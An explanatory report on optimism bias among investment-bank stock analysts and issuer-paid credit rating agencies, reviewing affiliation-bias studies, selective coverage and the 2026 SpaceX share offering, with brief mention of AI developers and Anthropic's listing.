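# Forecaster Bias Among Investment-Bank Stock Analysts and Issuer-Paid Credit Rating Agencies, and What It Implies for AI Developers' Claims

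## Who are stock analysts and credit rating agencies, and who pays them?

Stock analysts and credit rating agencies make forecasts that investors use to decide what to buy. A stock analyst estimates what a company will earn and what its shares are worth. A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Both get much of their income, directly or through an employer, from the companies they assess. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to measure how much that income biases the forecasts. AI developers now raise a similar question because they publish forecasts and safety assessments of systems they sell.

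The stock analysts in this report are sell-side analysts, who work for banks or brokers and publish research on companies for investors. Their most important readers are institutional investors, who manage pension funds and other large pools of savings.

### One company's share offering

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. It sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). SpaceX hired 23 banks as underwriters, which sell a company's new shares or bonds to investors for a fee. Of each $135, SpaceX received $134.10 and the banks received $0.90, or $500 million in total, according to the prospectus cover quoted in orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*. Five of the banks, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan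 Stanley, handled roughly 85% of the shares and so took most of the fee (Tully, *SpaceX stock falls back to earth*, 2026).

That fee was a very small proportion of the offering. The customary rate is 7% for ordinary US offerings, which raise roughly $39 million to $157 million in today's money. The University of Florida's *Gross Spread for Moderate Size IPOs, 1980-2025* uses 7% as the dividing line when it sorts deals by cost. At that rate, banks earn $7 million on a $100 million offering.

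Investors who bought at $135 had a 19% gain by the close of the first day, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). That was a paper gain of about $14 billion, which SpaceX might have kept by charging more. First-day gains like this are normal. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, for 9,343 US offerings between 1980 and 2025: the mean first-day gain was 19.0% and the median 7.0%. An underwriter therefore serves both investors, who want a low price, and the company, which wants a high one. The underwriter's analyst writes for the investors, but the company pays the underwriter's fee out of its proceeds.

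Underwriters' analysts publish nothing on a company during the quiet period, the days just after a share offering, so that investors have to rely on the prospectus and the audited accounts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves, set the current US minimum in *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) at 10 days after a first offering and three days after a later one. Before 2015, the wait after a first offering was 25 or 40 days. SpaceX's banks still waited 25 days, which Tully describes as typical. The rules may change again, since FINRA's policy agenda for October 2026 lists the research rules as under review, with no amendment filed.

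Most of the reports on SpaceX appeared on 7 July. Seventeen underwriters set a target for the share price, from $190 at Stifel to $800 at Raymond James, with a median of $225. The shares had closed at about $160 the day before, so every target implied a rise. Within two weeks the price had dropped below $135 and was falling toward $125, some 41% below its June peak of about $211. In early December it was $132.01, according to the Investing.com page *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*. This counts against the targets but does not yet refute them, because price targets normally look 12 to 18 months ahead.

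### What an analyst publishes

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack describe a stock analyst's daily work in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). The analyst gathers information from a company's managers, customers and suppliers, turns it into estimates, and presents them to investors in reports and meetings. In the 1990s, salespeople phoned larger clients before the market opened to tell them of any change in the analyst's opinion, while smaller clients might learn of it only when the printed report arrived by post. This work produces four kinds of judgement.

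| Output | What it states | What can settle it later |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast | Profit per share for a given quarter or year | The profit the company reports |
| Long-term growth forecast | Yearly profit growth over about three to five years | Reported growth, after a wait of several years |
| Price target | The share price, usually 12 to 18 months ahead | The price on that date, which also moves with the whole market |
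| Recommendation | Advice on the share, usually buy, hold or sell | No single figure; only the share's return against some benchmark |

Earnings forecasts are the easiest to score, because the company reports its actual earnings on a known date. Long-term growth forecasts can also be checked against actual results, but by then the analyst may have changed jobs or the company may have merged with another. Recommendations are harder to score. FINRA requires each firm to define its ratings, including any benchmark and the time horizon, but two firms can define "buy" differently, and an outsider who scores them has to choose a period and a benchmark. Investors still act on recommendations. Michaely and Womack cite earlier work by Womack in which a share typically rose 3% on the day of a new buy recommendation and trading in it doubled.

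FINRA also requires each firm to publish the percentages of its ratings that are buy, hold and sell, and the share of companies in each category that were recent banking clients. William Blair's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Research Initiation* discloses that SpaceX is a banking client and that the firm's ratings are 73% buy, 26% hold and 1% sell. The firm had done banking work for 13% of the companies it rated buy, 2% of those it rated hold and none of those it rated sell. These disclosures don't tell readers how much to discount a rating because of the banking tie.

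### Who pays for the research

Most institutional investors have traditionally paid for research through commissions, the fees brokers charge for carrying out trades, rather than buying it separately. The bank's other businesses help cover the cost. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005) describe three pressures towards optimism that result from this arrangement: underwriting fees, trading commissions and access to company managers.

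Underwriting fees matter because a company that dislikes an analyst's opinion can take its next offering to another bank. Michaely and Womack cite surveys from the 1990s in which about 75% of executives who had taken a company public called the research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in their choice of lead underwriter. They also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 1992, that stated as policy "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Future fees can matter more than past ones. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect SpaceX to need around $84 billion of outside capital a year from 2027 to 2034. Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) points out that the same Wall Street firms would raise most of it, for a fee. The analysts' own forecast therefore roughly indicates how much business a sell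 recommendation would put at risk.

US rules now block the more direct ways that investment banking can influence research. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts may not solicit banking business, as FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, notes in *Time to Move On*. But analysts can still see which companies are their bank's clients.

Trading commissions also encourage optimism. A buy recommendation may interest any investor with cash, but a sell recommendation is useful mainly to people who already own the share. Anyone else who wants to bet on a fall has to borrow shares and sell them, which many investors cannot or will not do. Optimistic research therefore tends to produce more trades, even for a broker that does no underwriting.

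Analysts rely on access to a company's managers for information. Managers who resent a report can stop returning the analyst's calls, which leaves the analyst with less to tell clients. Every analyst who covers the company faces this risk, whoever the employer is, so comparing the underwriters' analysts with everyone else will not reveal its effect.

Analysts' need for a good reputation with investors works against these pressures. *Institutional Investor* magazine runs an annual poll in which fund managers name the best analysts in each industry, and research directors consult the results when they set pay. Many funds also ask their portfolio managers which brokers' research helped them, and divide commissions accordingly. So although a bullish note may bring in trades in the short term, repeated bad advice may lose the broker its place on a fund's list.

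Ljungqvist and colleagues tested whether this restraint has any effect, using recommendations on 6,337 non-financial companies from 1994 to 2000. They found that, all else equal, the same analyst was more cautious about shares owned mostly by institutions than about other shares. That fits their argument that professional readers punish slanted advice and private individuals mostly do not. Another possible explanation is that institutions hold companies about which analysts have less room to exaggerate, though the study controlled for several company characteristics. An analyst's reputation also depends on more than accuracy. In the poll that Michaely and Womack describe, two of the four categories, stock picking and earnings estimates, bear directly on whether the analyst was right. The other two are written reports and overall service.

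### What a credit rating states, and who buys it

Companies also raise money by borrowing. Goldman Sachs' analysts expect SpaceX to need about $270 billion of debt between 2026 and 2030. A company that borrows on a large scale usually issues bonds, which are tradable promises to repay with interest. Buyers want to know how safe a bond is, and a credit rating is a letter grade of that safety. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business.

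The grades look interchangeable and do not measure quite the same thing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report for the official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis, explains the difference. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, meaning the chance that the borrower fails to pay as promised. Moody's grades expected loss:

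expected loss = probability of default × share of the investment lost in a default

If a bond has a 2% chance of default, and investors would lose 40% of their money in a default, its expected loss is 0.8%. Moody's has a benchmark expected loss for each grade. For its top grade, Aaa, the expected loss over five years is below 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa1, near the bottom of what the market calls investment grade, it is below 0.605%, or $6,050.

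US regulators began using these grades in their rules in 1931, when the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks carry publicly traded bonds at book value only if they were rated BBB or better. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. Under a 2001 rule, a US bank needed five times as much capital for a BBB mortgage security as for one rated AAA or AA, and ten times as much for one rated BB. Other rules limited what money market funds, pension funds and banks could buy. Investors also relied on ratings because many lacked the staff to analyse every bond, and the agencies saw information about borrowers that investors did not. A high grade was valuable to the seller of a bond even when buyers learned nothing new from it, because the grade determined who could buy the bond and how much capital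 they had to hold against it.

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. John Moody published the first ones in 1909, in a book on US railroad bonds, and for decades the agencies sold their analysis to subscribers. During the 1970s they switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. The agency's fee is for the opinion itself, whereas a company's money reaches a stock analyst indirectly, through an employer with other lines of business, and US rules now put a barrier between that business and the analyst's pay.

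### What bias means and how to measure it

Bias is systematic error in one direction, while inaccuracy is the size of the errors in either direction. Suppose three analysts forecast a company's profit for the year, and the mean of their forecasts is $2.10 a share. That mean is the consensus, which can be either the mean or the median of all current forecasts. The company then reports $2.00 a share.

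| Analyst | Forecast | Error against the outcome | Distance from the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $2.30 | +$0.30 | +$0.20 |
| Birch | $2.20 | +$0.20 | +$0.10 |
| Cole | $1.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.30 |

Birch and Cole are equally inaccurate, in opposite directions. The three errors average +$0.10 with their signs, which is a lean towards optimism, and about $0.23 without their signs, which measures inaccuracy. One year's errors prove little about any of them. Birch would be biased if it were 20 cents too high in each of twenty years, while Cole would be just as inaccurate but unbiased if it were 20 cents too low in half of those years and 20 cents too high in the rest.

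Unexpected events can distort a comparison between forecasts and outcomes. If a recession had cut profit to $1.50, every error would have grown by 50 cents, and three reasonable forecasters would have looked wildly optimistic. Measuring each forecast's distance from the consensus avoids this problem, because such a shock affects every forecaster's error equally. This method also works for recommendations, which have no outcome to compare them with. Ljungqvist and colleagues used absolute forecast error for earnings and distance from the consensus for recommendations. They found no sign that the pressures that inflated recommendations also made earnings forecasts less accurate, so a study of one output can miss bias in another.

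Comparing forecasts with the consensus cannot detect optimism that all the analysts share, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. Researchers therefore often compare groups of analysts. An affiliated analyst works for a firm that has an investment banking relationship with the company, and affiliation bias is how much more optimistic affiliated analysts are than unaffiliated ones about the same company. If Ash's bank was the underwriter and the other two analysts had no such tie, the gap is $2.30 minus their average of $2.00, or 30 cents.

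With SpaceX even that comparison is hard to make, because nearly every large Wall Street bank took part in the sale. The consensus price target also depended on which analysts were counted. Tully's median for the underwriters was $225, The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026) gave an average of $236, and Axios, using 21 analysts tracked by the data firm FactSet, gave about $247. Goldman Sachs set its target at $205, as Cabili (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*. That was lower than all three figures, but it was still 28% above the market price and came with a buy rating.

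Credit ratings pose a different difficulty because the event they forecast hardly ever happens. If investors lose half their money when an Aaa bond defaults, Moody's benchmark allows roughly one default in 31,000 such bonds over five years. If an agency were so lenient that the true rate was ten times higher, an investor who held 1,000 of its Aaa bonds for those five years would still have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no defaults, provided the bonds fail independently.

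## Do analysts rate their own bank's clients more favourably?

On average, they do. Affiliated analysts give clearly more favourable recommendations than other analysts and slightly higher long-term growth forecasts, but their near-term earnings forecasts are about the same. The two main American studies of the 1990s disagree about whether investors lose money by following affiliated analysts.

### Companies new to the stock market

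Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In First Call, a service that collected brokers' daily comments for professional investors, they found 360 new or changed recommendations from the companies' first year of trading, covering 200 of the companies. Of the 360 recommendations, 214 were buys and three were sells. None of the sells came from a lead underwriter, the bank that runs an offering and sets its price.

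The study compared lead underwriters' analysts with analysts at every other broker. Some of those brokers also had ties to the issuers through lesser roles in the same offerings, so the measured gap may understate the true one.

In the first two months after an offering, mostly the quiet period and the weeks just after it, lead underwriters' analysts issued 75 buy recommendations and all other analysts issued 50. The often-quoted figure of 50% more buys comes from these counts. It is weak evidence of bias, because a company expects its underwriter's analyst to start coverage promptly. By the end of the first year, the count was 112 for lead underwriters' analysts and 102 for all others.

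Share prices are more informative. Michaely and Womack used excess returns, which are a share's return minus the return on companies of similar market value. If a share gains 10% while those companies gain 15%, its excess return is −5%.

Shares had fallen 1.6% on this measure in the 30 trading days before a lead underwriter's analyst issued a buy recommendation, but had risen 4.1% before a buy from another broker. This fits the suspicion that underwriters give a "booster shot" to clients whose shares are slipping. In the three days around the recommendation, shares rose 2.7% if it came from the lead underwriter and 4.4% if it came from another broker. Investors may have discounted the underwriter's advice, but the difference is not statistically significant (its t-statistic is 1.55, and the usual threshold is about 2). Over the following twelve months, the underwriters' picks returned −5.3%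 and the other brokers' picks +13.1%. That 18.4-point gap is significant, and it shrinks only to 15.5 points after adjustment for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation.

The most dramatic figures cover two years from the offering and sort companies by who recommended them.

| Who issued a buy in the first year | Companies | Mean two-year excess return | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
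| Lead underwriter only | 63 | −18.1% | −51.9% |
| Other brokers only | 44 | +45.0% | +23.1% |
| Both | 41 | +33.6% | −8.8% |
| No recommendation found | 191 | −2.3% | −36.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is 63 points in the means and 75 in the medians, but no investor could have earned it by following the advice. The returns are measured from the offer price, so they include any gain before a broker recommended the share, and other brokers tended to recommend shares that had already risen. The 18-point gap, which is measured from the recommendation, is a better estimate of what the underwriters' advice cost investors.

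Underwriters' analysts' recommendations did not move prices more or make more money afterwards than outsiders' did, as they should have if the banks had learned more by examining the company closely before selling its shares. Michaely and Womack compared each of 14 large brokers' recommendations on its own offerings with its recommendations on other banks' offerings. At 12 of the 14, the clients did worse over the next year, which suggests that the banks were not simply poor judges of shares in general. If clients and non-clients had been equally likely to do better, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

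Even this comparison is imperfect, because a bank could pick which of its rivals' offerings to recommend, while its own clients expected coverage whatever their prospects. The comparison also doesn't show whether the analysts slanted their views or their banks had won the business because they already thought highly of the company.

### Two analysts, one company

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, dealt with the first problem by comparing analysts who covered the same company. They started from 2,400 share sales by already-listed companies between 1989 and 1994. They paired each affiliated analyst's last forecast before the sale with an unaffiliated analyst's forecast for the same company, made within 60 days. For growth forecasts, which analysts issue less often, they allowed a year. The averages for lead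 underwriters' analysts were as follows.

| Output | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast, current year (as % of share price) | 7.04% | 7.09% | 775 |
| Earnings forecast, next year (as % of share price) | 9.88% | 9.80% | 745 |
| Long-term growth forecast, per year | 21.29% | 20.73% | 467 |
| Recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 | 436 |

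Lead underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts make statistically indistinguishable earnings forecasts. Their growth forecasts differ by 0.56 points, which is marginally significant in a test of means and clearly significant in a test of medians. The lead underwriters' analysts give recommendations that are more favourable by about a third of a grade, a large difference given that analysts rarely use the bottom two grades. About 80% of them said buy or strong buy, compared with 61% of the unaffiliated analysts. Fewer than 1% of the lead underwriters' analysts said sell or strong sell, compared with almost 6% of the unaffiliated analysts.

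Investors seem to have at least partly understood this. In the first year after a share sale, the price fell 0.7% over three days when an unaffiliated analyst said "hold" and 0.9% when one said "sell". It fell about 2.8% when the lead underwriter's analyst said "hold", so investors treated the underwriter's "hold" as worse news than an outsider's "sell". But they responded to buys from both groups in much the same way.

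That would have been a mistake if the underwriters' buys had later performed worse than other analysts' buys, as they did in Michaely and Womack's sample. Lin and McNichols followed each recommendation until the analyst changed or dropped it, for up to 250 trading days, and found no significant difference in returns between the two groups. The underwriters' strong buys did 0.5 percentage points worse in the first year and 0.9 points better in the second. These estimates are imprecise, and the first-year figure is compatible with a true shortfall of about 4 points.

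The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lin and McNichols asked whether an underwriter's "buy" was worth less than an outsider's on the same pool of companies, while Michaely and Womack's returns also reflect which companies each side chose to recommend. It is quite possible that an underwriter's buy on an established company is as good as anyone else's, but that a newly listed company recommended only by its own underwriter is a poor investment. New companies also have short public records, which leave more room for a flattering opinion. Underwriters' analysts made more favourable recommendations in both kinds of offering, but the evidence that investors lost money by following them comes from new companies in a single two-year period.

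### Banks that hope for business

An analyst's employer may also want to please companies it has never served. To capture this, Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, examined each employer's sources of revenue rather than its individual client relationships. They used the annual accounts that US brokers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave the shares of revenue from investment banking and from trading commissions for 232 firms. They matched these accounts to 110,493 recommendations by 4,089 analysts from 1994 to 2003.

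This method also avoids a difficulty in the earlier studies. A company can choose an underwriter whose analyst already likes it, but it has little influence over how much of a bank's total revenue comes from banking.

Agrawal and Chen compared each analyst's recommendation at the end of every quarter with the median for the same company. Analysts at firms that relied more on investment banking were modestly more optimistic. About 26% of all recommendations were above the median, and the chance of one rose by 1.5 percentage points when a firm's banking share of revenue was one standard deviation (12 percentage points) higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the commission share went with a rise of about 0.3 points. The raw averages don't fully fit this pattern, because strong sells, about 1% of the total, came from firms with a slightly higher banking share than strong buys did.

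This small effect is consistent with the gap Lin and McNichols found, because revenue shares describe a whole firm, and most of the companies its analysts cover are not about to sell shares. Analysts probably face most of the pressure when they cover the few that are. In Lin and McNichols' data, the gap between lead underwriters' analysts and unaffiliated analysts was about half a grade in the year before a share sale and the six months after it. Three years before or after the sale, it was about a fifth of a grade.

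Agrawal and Chen also found that share prices rose less after upgrades from firms with larger conflicts of interest, and fell further after those firms' downgrades. Returns over the following year were unrelated to the size of the conflict. Their evidence suggests that the market as a whole adjusted for the bias, even during the share bubble of the late 1990s, when banking revenue affected recommendations most.

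### Why hard-to-score judgements show the most bias

Lin and McNichols found the clearest differences in the outputs that are hardest to check. An analyst risks less by being optimistic in these outputs, because the year's results soon expose an inflated earnings forecast, whereas an analyst whose "buy" has lost money can always say that the stock needs more time. Agrawal and Chen found the same pattern in a companion paper using their revenue measure. Conflicts were associated with higher long-term growth forecasts but not with higher short-term earnings forecasts.

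The same pattern could arise without bias if companies choose underwriters whose analysts are already optimistic about their long-term prospects. Two analysts who agree about this year's profit can honestly disagree about the next five years, and a company choosing an underwriter will care more about the long-term forecast, because long-term profits determine what its shares are worth.

Estimates of the bias in growth forecasts differ widely. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) also found that affiliated analysts forecast faster growth, and according to Lin and McNichols, who cite an earlier version of that study, the gap was about 4 percentage points a year. The difference matters because growth compounds. If a company earns $1.00 a share and an unaffiliated analyst expects growth of 20.73% a year, forecast earnings after five years are $2.56 a share. An extra 0.56 points a year raises that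 figure by about 2%, and an extra 4 points raises it by about 18%.

Lin and McNichols suspect that much of the larger gap comes from the choice of companies, since the other study did not compare analysts covering the same company, and affiliated analysts may cover smaller, faster-growing firms. If so, 0.56 points is the better estimate of how much affiliated and unaffiliated analysts differ on the same company. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan also concluded that share prices did not correct for the optimism in growth forecasts. This is hard to reconcile with investors marking down an underwriter's "hold", and Lin and McNichols could not explain why investors would correct for optimism in recommendations but not in forecasts.

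Price targets are an intermediate case, and are easier to score than recommendations. *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisee De Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025) examined about 63,750 targets for US companies from 2004 to 2014, after the Global Settlement had separated research from investment banking at the largest banks. The study was mainly about whether brokers that employ more women publish less inflated targets, but it first measured the effect of affiliation. Targets from lead underwriters' analysts implied a rise of 22.7% over twelve months, compared with 21.3% for other analysts' targets. Adjusting for the company, the year and the analyst's experience reduced the gap from 1.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

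That difference is small compared with the optimism the two groups shared. The average target implied a 21% rise over twelve months, while share prices grew by about 10% a year. When the twelve months ended, the share price was below target in 65.8% of cases for affiliated analysts and 63.9% for the rest. An investor who ignored every affiliated analyst would have avoided very little of the error.

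These failures are easy to count, yet analysts go on setting high targets. One reason may be that nobody whose opinion matters to them tracks the failures. Charalambous and colleagues point out that the main published rankings of analysts leave price targets out. A checkable outcome restrains a forecaster only if someone checks it and the result affects the forecaster's career.

### Ties and the decision to publish

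A banking tie can also influence whether an analyst writes about a company at all. Evidence comes from China, where brokers used to publish research on companies before their shares began to trade. In *Pre-IPO Analyst Coverage*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 859 offerings there from 2009 to 2012, each covered by an average of 10.6 brokers before trading started. The underwriter's own analysts wrote very few of these reports. They instead looked at brokers that shared a large shareholder with the underwriter, a weaker tie than affiliation.

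These connected brokers covered 30% of the offerings they could have, compared with 15% for other brokers. They were more likely than others to publish only before the offer price was set, when a report could still help to raise it. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between connected and other analysts' earnings forecasts in their regressions, although their abstract says connected analysts were more optimistic. These forecasts were for the current or next financial year, and the American studies also found little or no bias in forecasts of that kind.

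The underwriters' own analysts in China look worse. According to Jia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Qian, Shao and Liao found highly overoptimistic forecasts in the valuation reports that underwriters gave to institutional investors during the same years. Banks kept those reports confidential until 2011, so for part of the period few outsiders could have checked them.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

The SpaceX offering of June 2026 appears to show analysts favouring their own banks' clients. All four banks that led the offering started coverage on 7 July with the equivalent of a buy rating, according to The Daily Upside, and Deutsche Bank's analysts called the company "the apex of civilizational ambition". The shares fell nearly 7% that day, to about $150. Among the new reports in a round-up by the broker XTB (2026), the only notably cautious opinion was a neutral rating from the research firm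 MoffettNathanson.

Yet much of the enthusiasm for SpaceX was normal for stock analysts. Three days later, Google's page for the share listed ratings from 28 analysts, of which 22 were buy, five hold and one sell. The share of buy ratings, 79%, is almost exactly what Lin and McNichols found among lead underwriters' analysts thirty years earlier. It is also close to William Blair's 73% for all the companies it covers.

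Most large banks were in the deal, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the banking tie on their analysts' ratings. The few outsiders who published before the offering disagreed with one another. The Star's *Oppenheimer launches Wall Street's first coverage of SpaceX with bullish outlook* (2026) reports that Oppenheimer was positive and that New Street Research set a target of $165. Morningstar, which sells research to investors, valued the company at $780 billion, or roughly $60 a share based on SpaceX's market value of about $2 trillion on 7 July (Evans, 2026, *SpaceX*). New Street's and Morningstar's figures were both below the underwriters' median target of $225, but the three outsiders are not a fair control group because they chose to publish a month earlier, before the shares had a market price.

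SpaceX's share price since then is weak evidence about analyst bias. At $132 in early December, it was about 12% below its close on the day the reports came out. Even a full year's return, measured against comparable companies, would be weak evidence. In Michaely and Womack's sample, 59% of the shares that lead underwriters recommended lagged similar companies over the next year, compared with 49% of those that other brokers recommended. At those rates, a share recommended by a lead underwriter is only 1.2 times as likely to lag as one recommended by another broker. A researcher would need around 400 recommendations of each kind to detect a difference of that size reliably.

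Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026. The minimum quiet period ended on 29 November, but if its underwriters wait the customary 25 days, their analysts will start to publish on 14 December. Readers can best judge that coverage by comparing it with what unaffiliated analysts say about Anthropic in the same weeks. The comparison will be more informative for growth forecasts and recommendations than for forecasts of next year's earnings.

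## Do analysts distort their views, or do optimists end up covering the stock?

Some analysts distort their views, and optimists also end up covering the stock. Three explanations predict much the same gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. In the strategic explanation, analysts misreport their views, for example by publishing a buy on a client's share that they think is a hold. In the non-strategic explanation, analysts write what they believe, and companies hire the banks whose analysts already like them. In the selective-coverage explanation, analysts who think poorly of a company publish nothing about it, so investors read only the favourable opinions.

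The cause of the bias matters for reform. Rules that keep bankers away from analysts may reduce misreporting, but they won't stop a company from hiring a bank with an enthusiastic analyst, and they can't make a sceptic publish.

### Hiring the most optimistic bank

Suppose analysts at five banks estimate a company's value honestly, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true value. The company hires the bank with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of the five is 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the other four average 0.29 below it. A researcher who compared the hired bank's estimate with the others would find an average gap of 1.45 standard deviations, even though no analyst had distorted an estimate.

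Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, liken this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth. An analyst who understood how companies choose banks would lower the estimate after learning that the bank had won the business. Real companies also choose banks for other reasons, so the effect must be smaller than in the example.

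A company has a sound reason to want an optimist. Kolasinski and Kothari (2004), in *Investment Banking and Analyst Objectivity*, point out that a bank can sell new shares more easily if its analyst believes in them. Managers typically met the competing banks' analysts before choosing, and so could judge how strongly each one held a favourable view. (US rules later restricted analysts' part in share offerings, and a 2012 law relaxed some of the restrictions.)

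Hiring the optimist does not distort the consensus, because the other four analysts can still publish. The average of all five estimates remains right.

### Which companies analysts add and drop

Selective coverage distorts the consensus because it leaves out the views of analysts who don't cover the stock. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien published the main evidence in 1997. They studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms who together covered 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). The records run from July 1987 to December 1994. They counted a company as newly added if it first appeared among an analyst's ratings more than six months after the analyst entered the database. The database marked the companies that analysts dropped.

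Sun and Liu (2010) reused these data in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, which gives the full breakdown. The last column of the table shows the companies' median return on equity for the next financial year to end, measured against the typical company in the same industry. Return on equity is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company, as recorded in its accounts.

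| Rating | Strong buy | Buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell | Later return on equity, relative to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating on a newly added company | 43.8% | 24.9% | 28.9% | 2.4% | +6.0 points |
| Later rating on a company already covered | 23.7% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 9.6% | +4.4 points |
| Last rating before the analyst dropped the company | 22.6% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 10.7% | +3.2 points |
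| Earlier rating on a company the analyst kept | 30.6% | 26.3% | 35.3% | 7.8% | +5.1 points |

Analysts gave newly added companies a buy or strong buy 69% of the time, compared with 49% for companies they already covered. For companies they were about to drop, the figure was 40%, compared with 57% for those they kept.

These opinions were informative. Companies the analysts newly added later earned more than those they already covered, and companies they dropped earned less than those they kept. Companies that none of the sampled analysts covered did worse still, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, but they probably also differed from the rest in size.

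An analyst who gives up on a company usually just stops writing about it, and investors may take a while to notice. Half of the last ratings before analysts dropped a company were holds, and only about one in nine was a sell. Sun and Liu found that being dropped was a sign of bad news that the last rating had not reflected. Among companies rated hold, those that analysts then dropped later had a return on equity 2.5 points above their industry, compared with 4.4 points for those they kept. Companies rated buy and then dropped had later earnings no better than those of companies rated hold and kept, so the last published rating was about one grade too favorable.

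Analysts' first ratings were, if anything, too harsh. Companies rated hold when analysts began covering them went on to report earnings about as good as those of already-covered companies rated buy. Sun and Liu suggest that analysts may start low to leave room for an upgrade. They also found that coverage decisions predicted share prices much less well than profits. In the six months after analysts dropped a company, the median share returned 1.7% less than companies of similar size, compared with 0.7% less for companies that analysts kept, and the results for individual rating grades were mixed.

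The analysts in this account are honest in what they publish, but they can still have commercial motives for staying silent. McNichols pointed to trading commissions, access to company managers and future banking business. She also speculated that analysts might warn fund managers by phone and drop the stock from their published coverage, so that other investors would not hear the bad news.

### What missing opinions do to a consensus

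Suppose that honest forecasts of a company's profit follow a normal distribution centred on the truth, and that analysts stay silent if their forecast is more than half a standard deviation too low. That removes 31% of the forecasts. The average error of those that remain, in standard deviations, is

average published error = φ(c) ÷ (1 − Φ(c))

Here c is the cutoff, φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff, and Φ(c) is the share of forecasts below it. With c = −0.5, this gives 0.352 ÷ 0.691 = 0.51, so the average published forecast is about half a standard deviation too high even though nobody lied. The 31% of forecasts that went unpublished average 1.14 standard deviations below the truth, and including them would bring the average error back to zero.

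If the true figure is $2.00 a share, the standard deviation of analysts' forecasts is 20 cents, and analysts with forecasts below $1.90 stay silent, the consensus is $2.10. Adding more analysts makes the average more stable, but it still settles at $2.10. The published forecasts also agree more closely than the analysts' real opinions do, with a standard deviation of 14 cents instead of 20. Readers who take agreement as a sign of reliability will therefore trust the consensus more than they should.

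When pessimistic analysts stay silent, the consensus also falls by less than analysts' opinions do. Suppose the company's prospects worsen, so that the true figure drops to $1.80 and every analyst's private forecast falls by 20 cents. If the cutoff stays at $1.90, 69% of analysts are now silent, and the consensus of the rest is $2.03, only 7 cents lower than before. The example exaggerates the speed of the effect, because real analysts can't all stop forecasting the moment prospects change. But a drop in the number of forecasts can itself be a warning, even if the consensus has barely moved.

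Nobody observes the forecasts that analysts keep to themselves, so the size of this bias is uncertain. An analyst's opinion is part insight and part error, and an analyst who covers only favourites selects for both. Only selecting for error creates bias, because if analysts covered only companies that really were going to do well, their high forecasts would be correct. McNichols and O'Brien's data show clearly that analysts selected for insight. It is less clear how much error they selected for, and Sun and Liu report that the original study found earnings forecasts to be more accurate for newly added companies than for others.

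Later researchers have used coverage itself as a forecast. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) starts from the premise that analysts with limited time strongly prefer to cover companies that will perform better, so the amount of coverage a company gets may indicate what analysts expect of it.

Selective coverage can explain optimism shared by all analysts more easily than it can explain affiliation bias. It can produce a gap between underwriters' analysts and others if underwriters' analysts fall silent sooner. If they published only estimates above the truth, while other analysts published estimates down to half a standard deviation below it, the average published error would be 0.80 standard deviations for underwriters' analysts and 0.51 for the others, a gap of 0.29. But companies expect their underwriter's analyst to publish, so an affiliated analyst with doubts is less free to stay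 silent.

### One analyst, two messages

One way to test for misreporting is to check whether an analyst's published opinions are consistent. An analyst who sincerely likes a company should be more optimistic than colleagues in both recommendations and earnings forecasts. One who wants to please the company has reason to raise only the recommendation, because fund managers check earnings forecasts and the company's managers may prefer a low forecast that they can beat.

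Malmendier and Shanthikumar applied this test to US recommendations and forecasts from February 1994 to December 2002. When affiliated analysts issued an earnings forecast, their recommendation on the same share was above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for unaffiliated analysts. Affiliated analysts' forecasts were above the consensus 39% of the time, compared with 35% for unaffiliated analysts, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among companies that had recently issued shares or bonds, and after allowing for the time of year, several groups of affiliated analysts made forecasts significantly below those of unaffiliated analysts.

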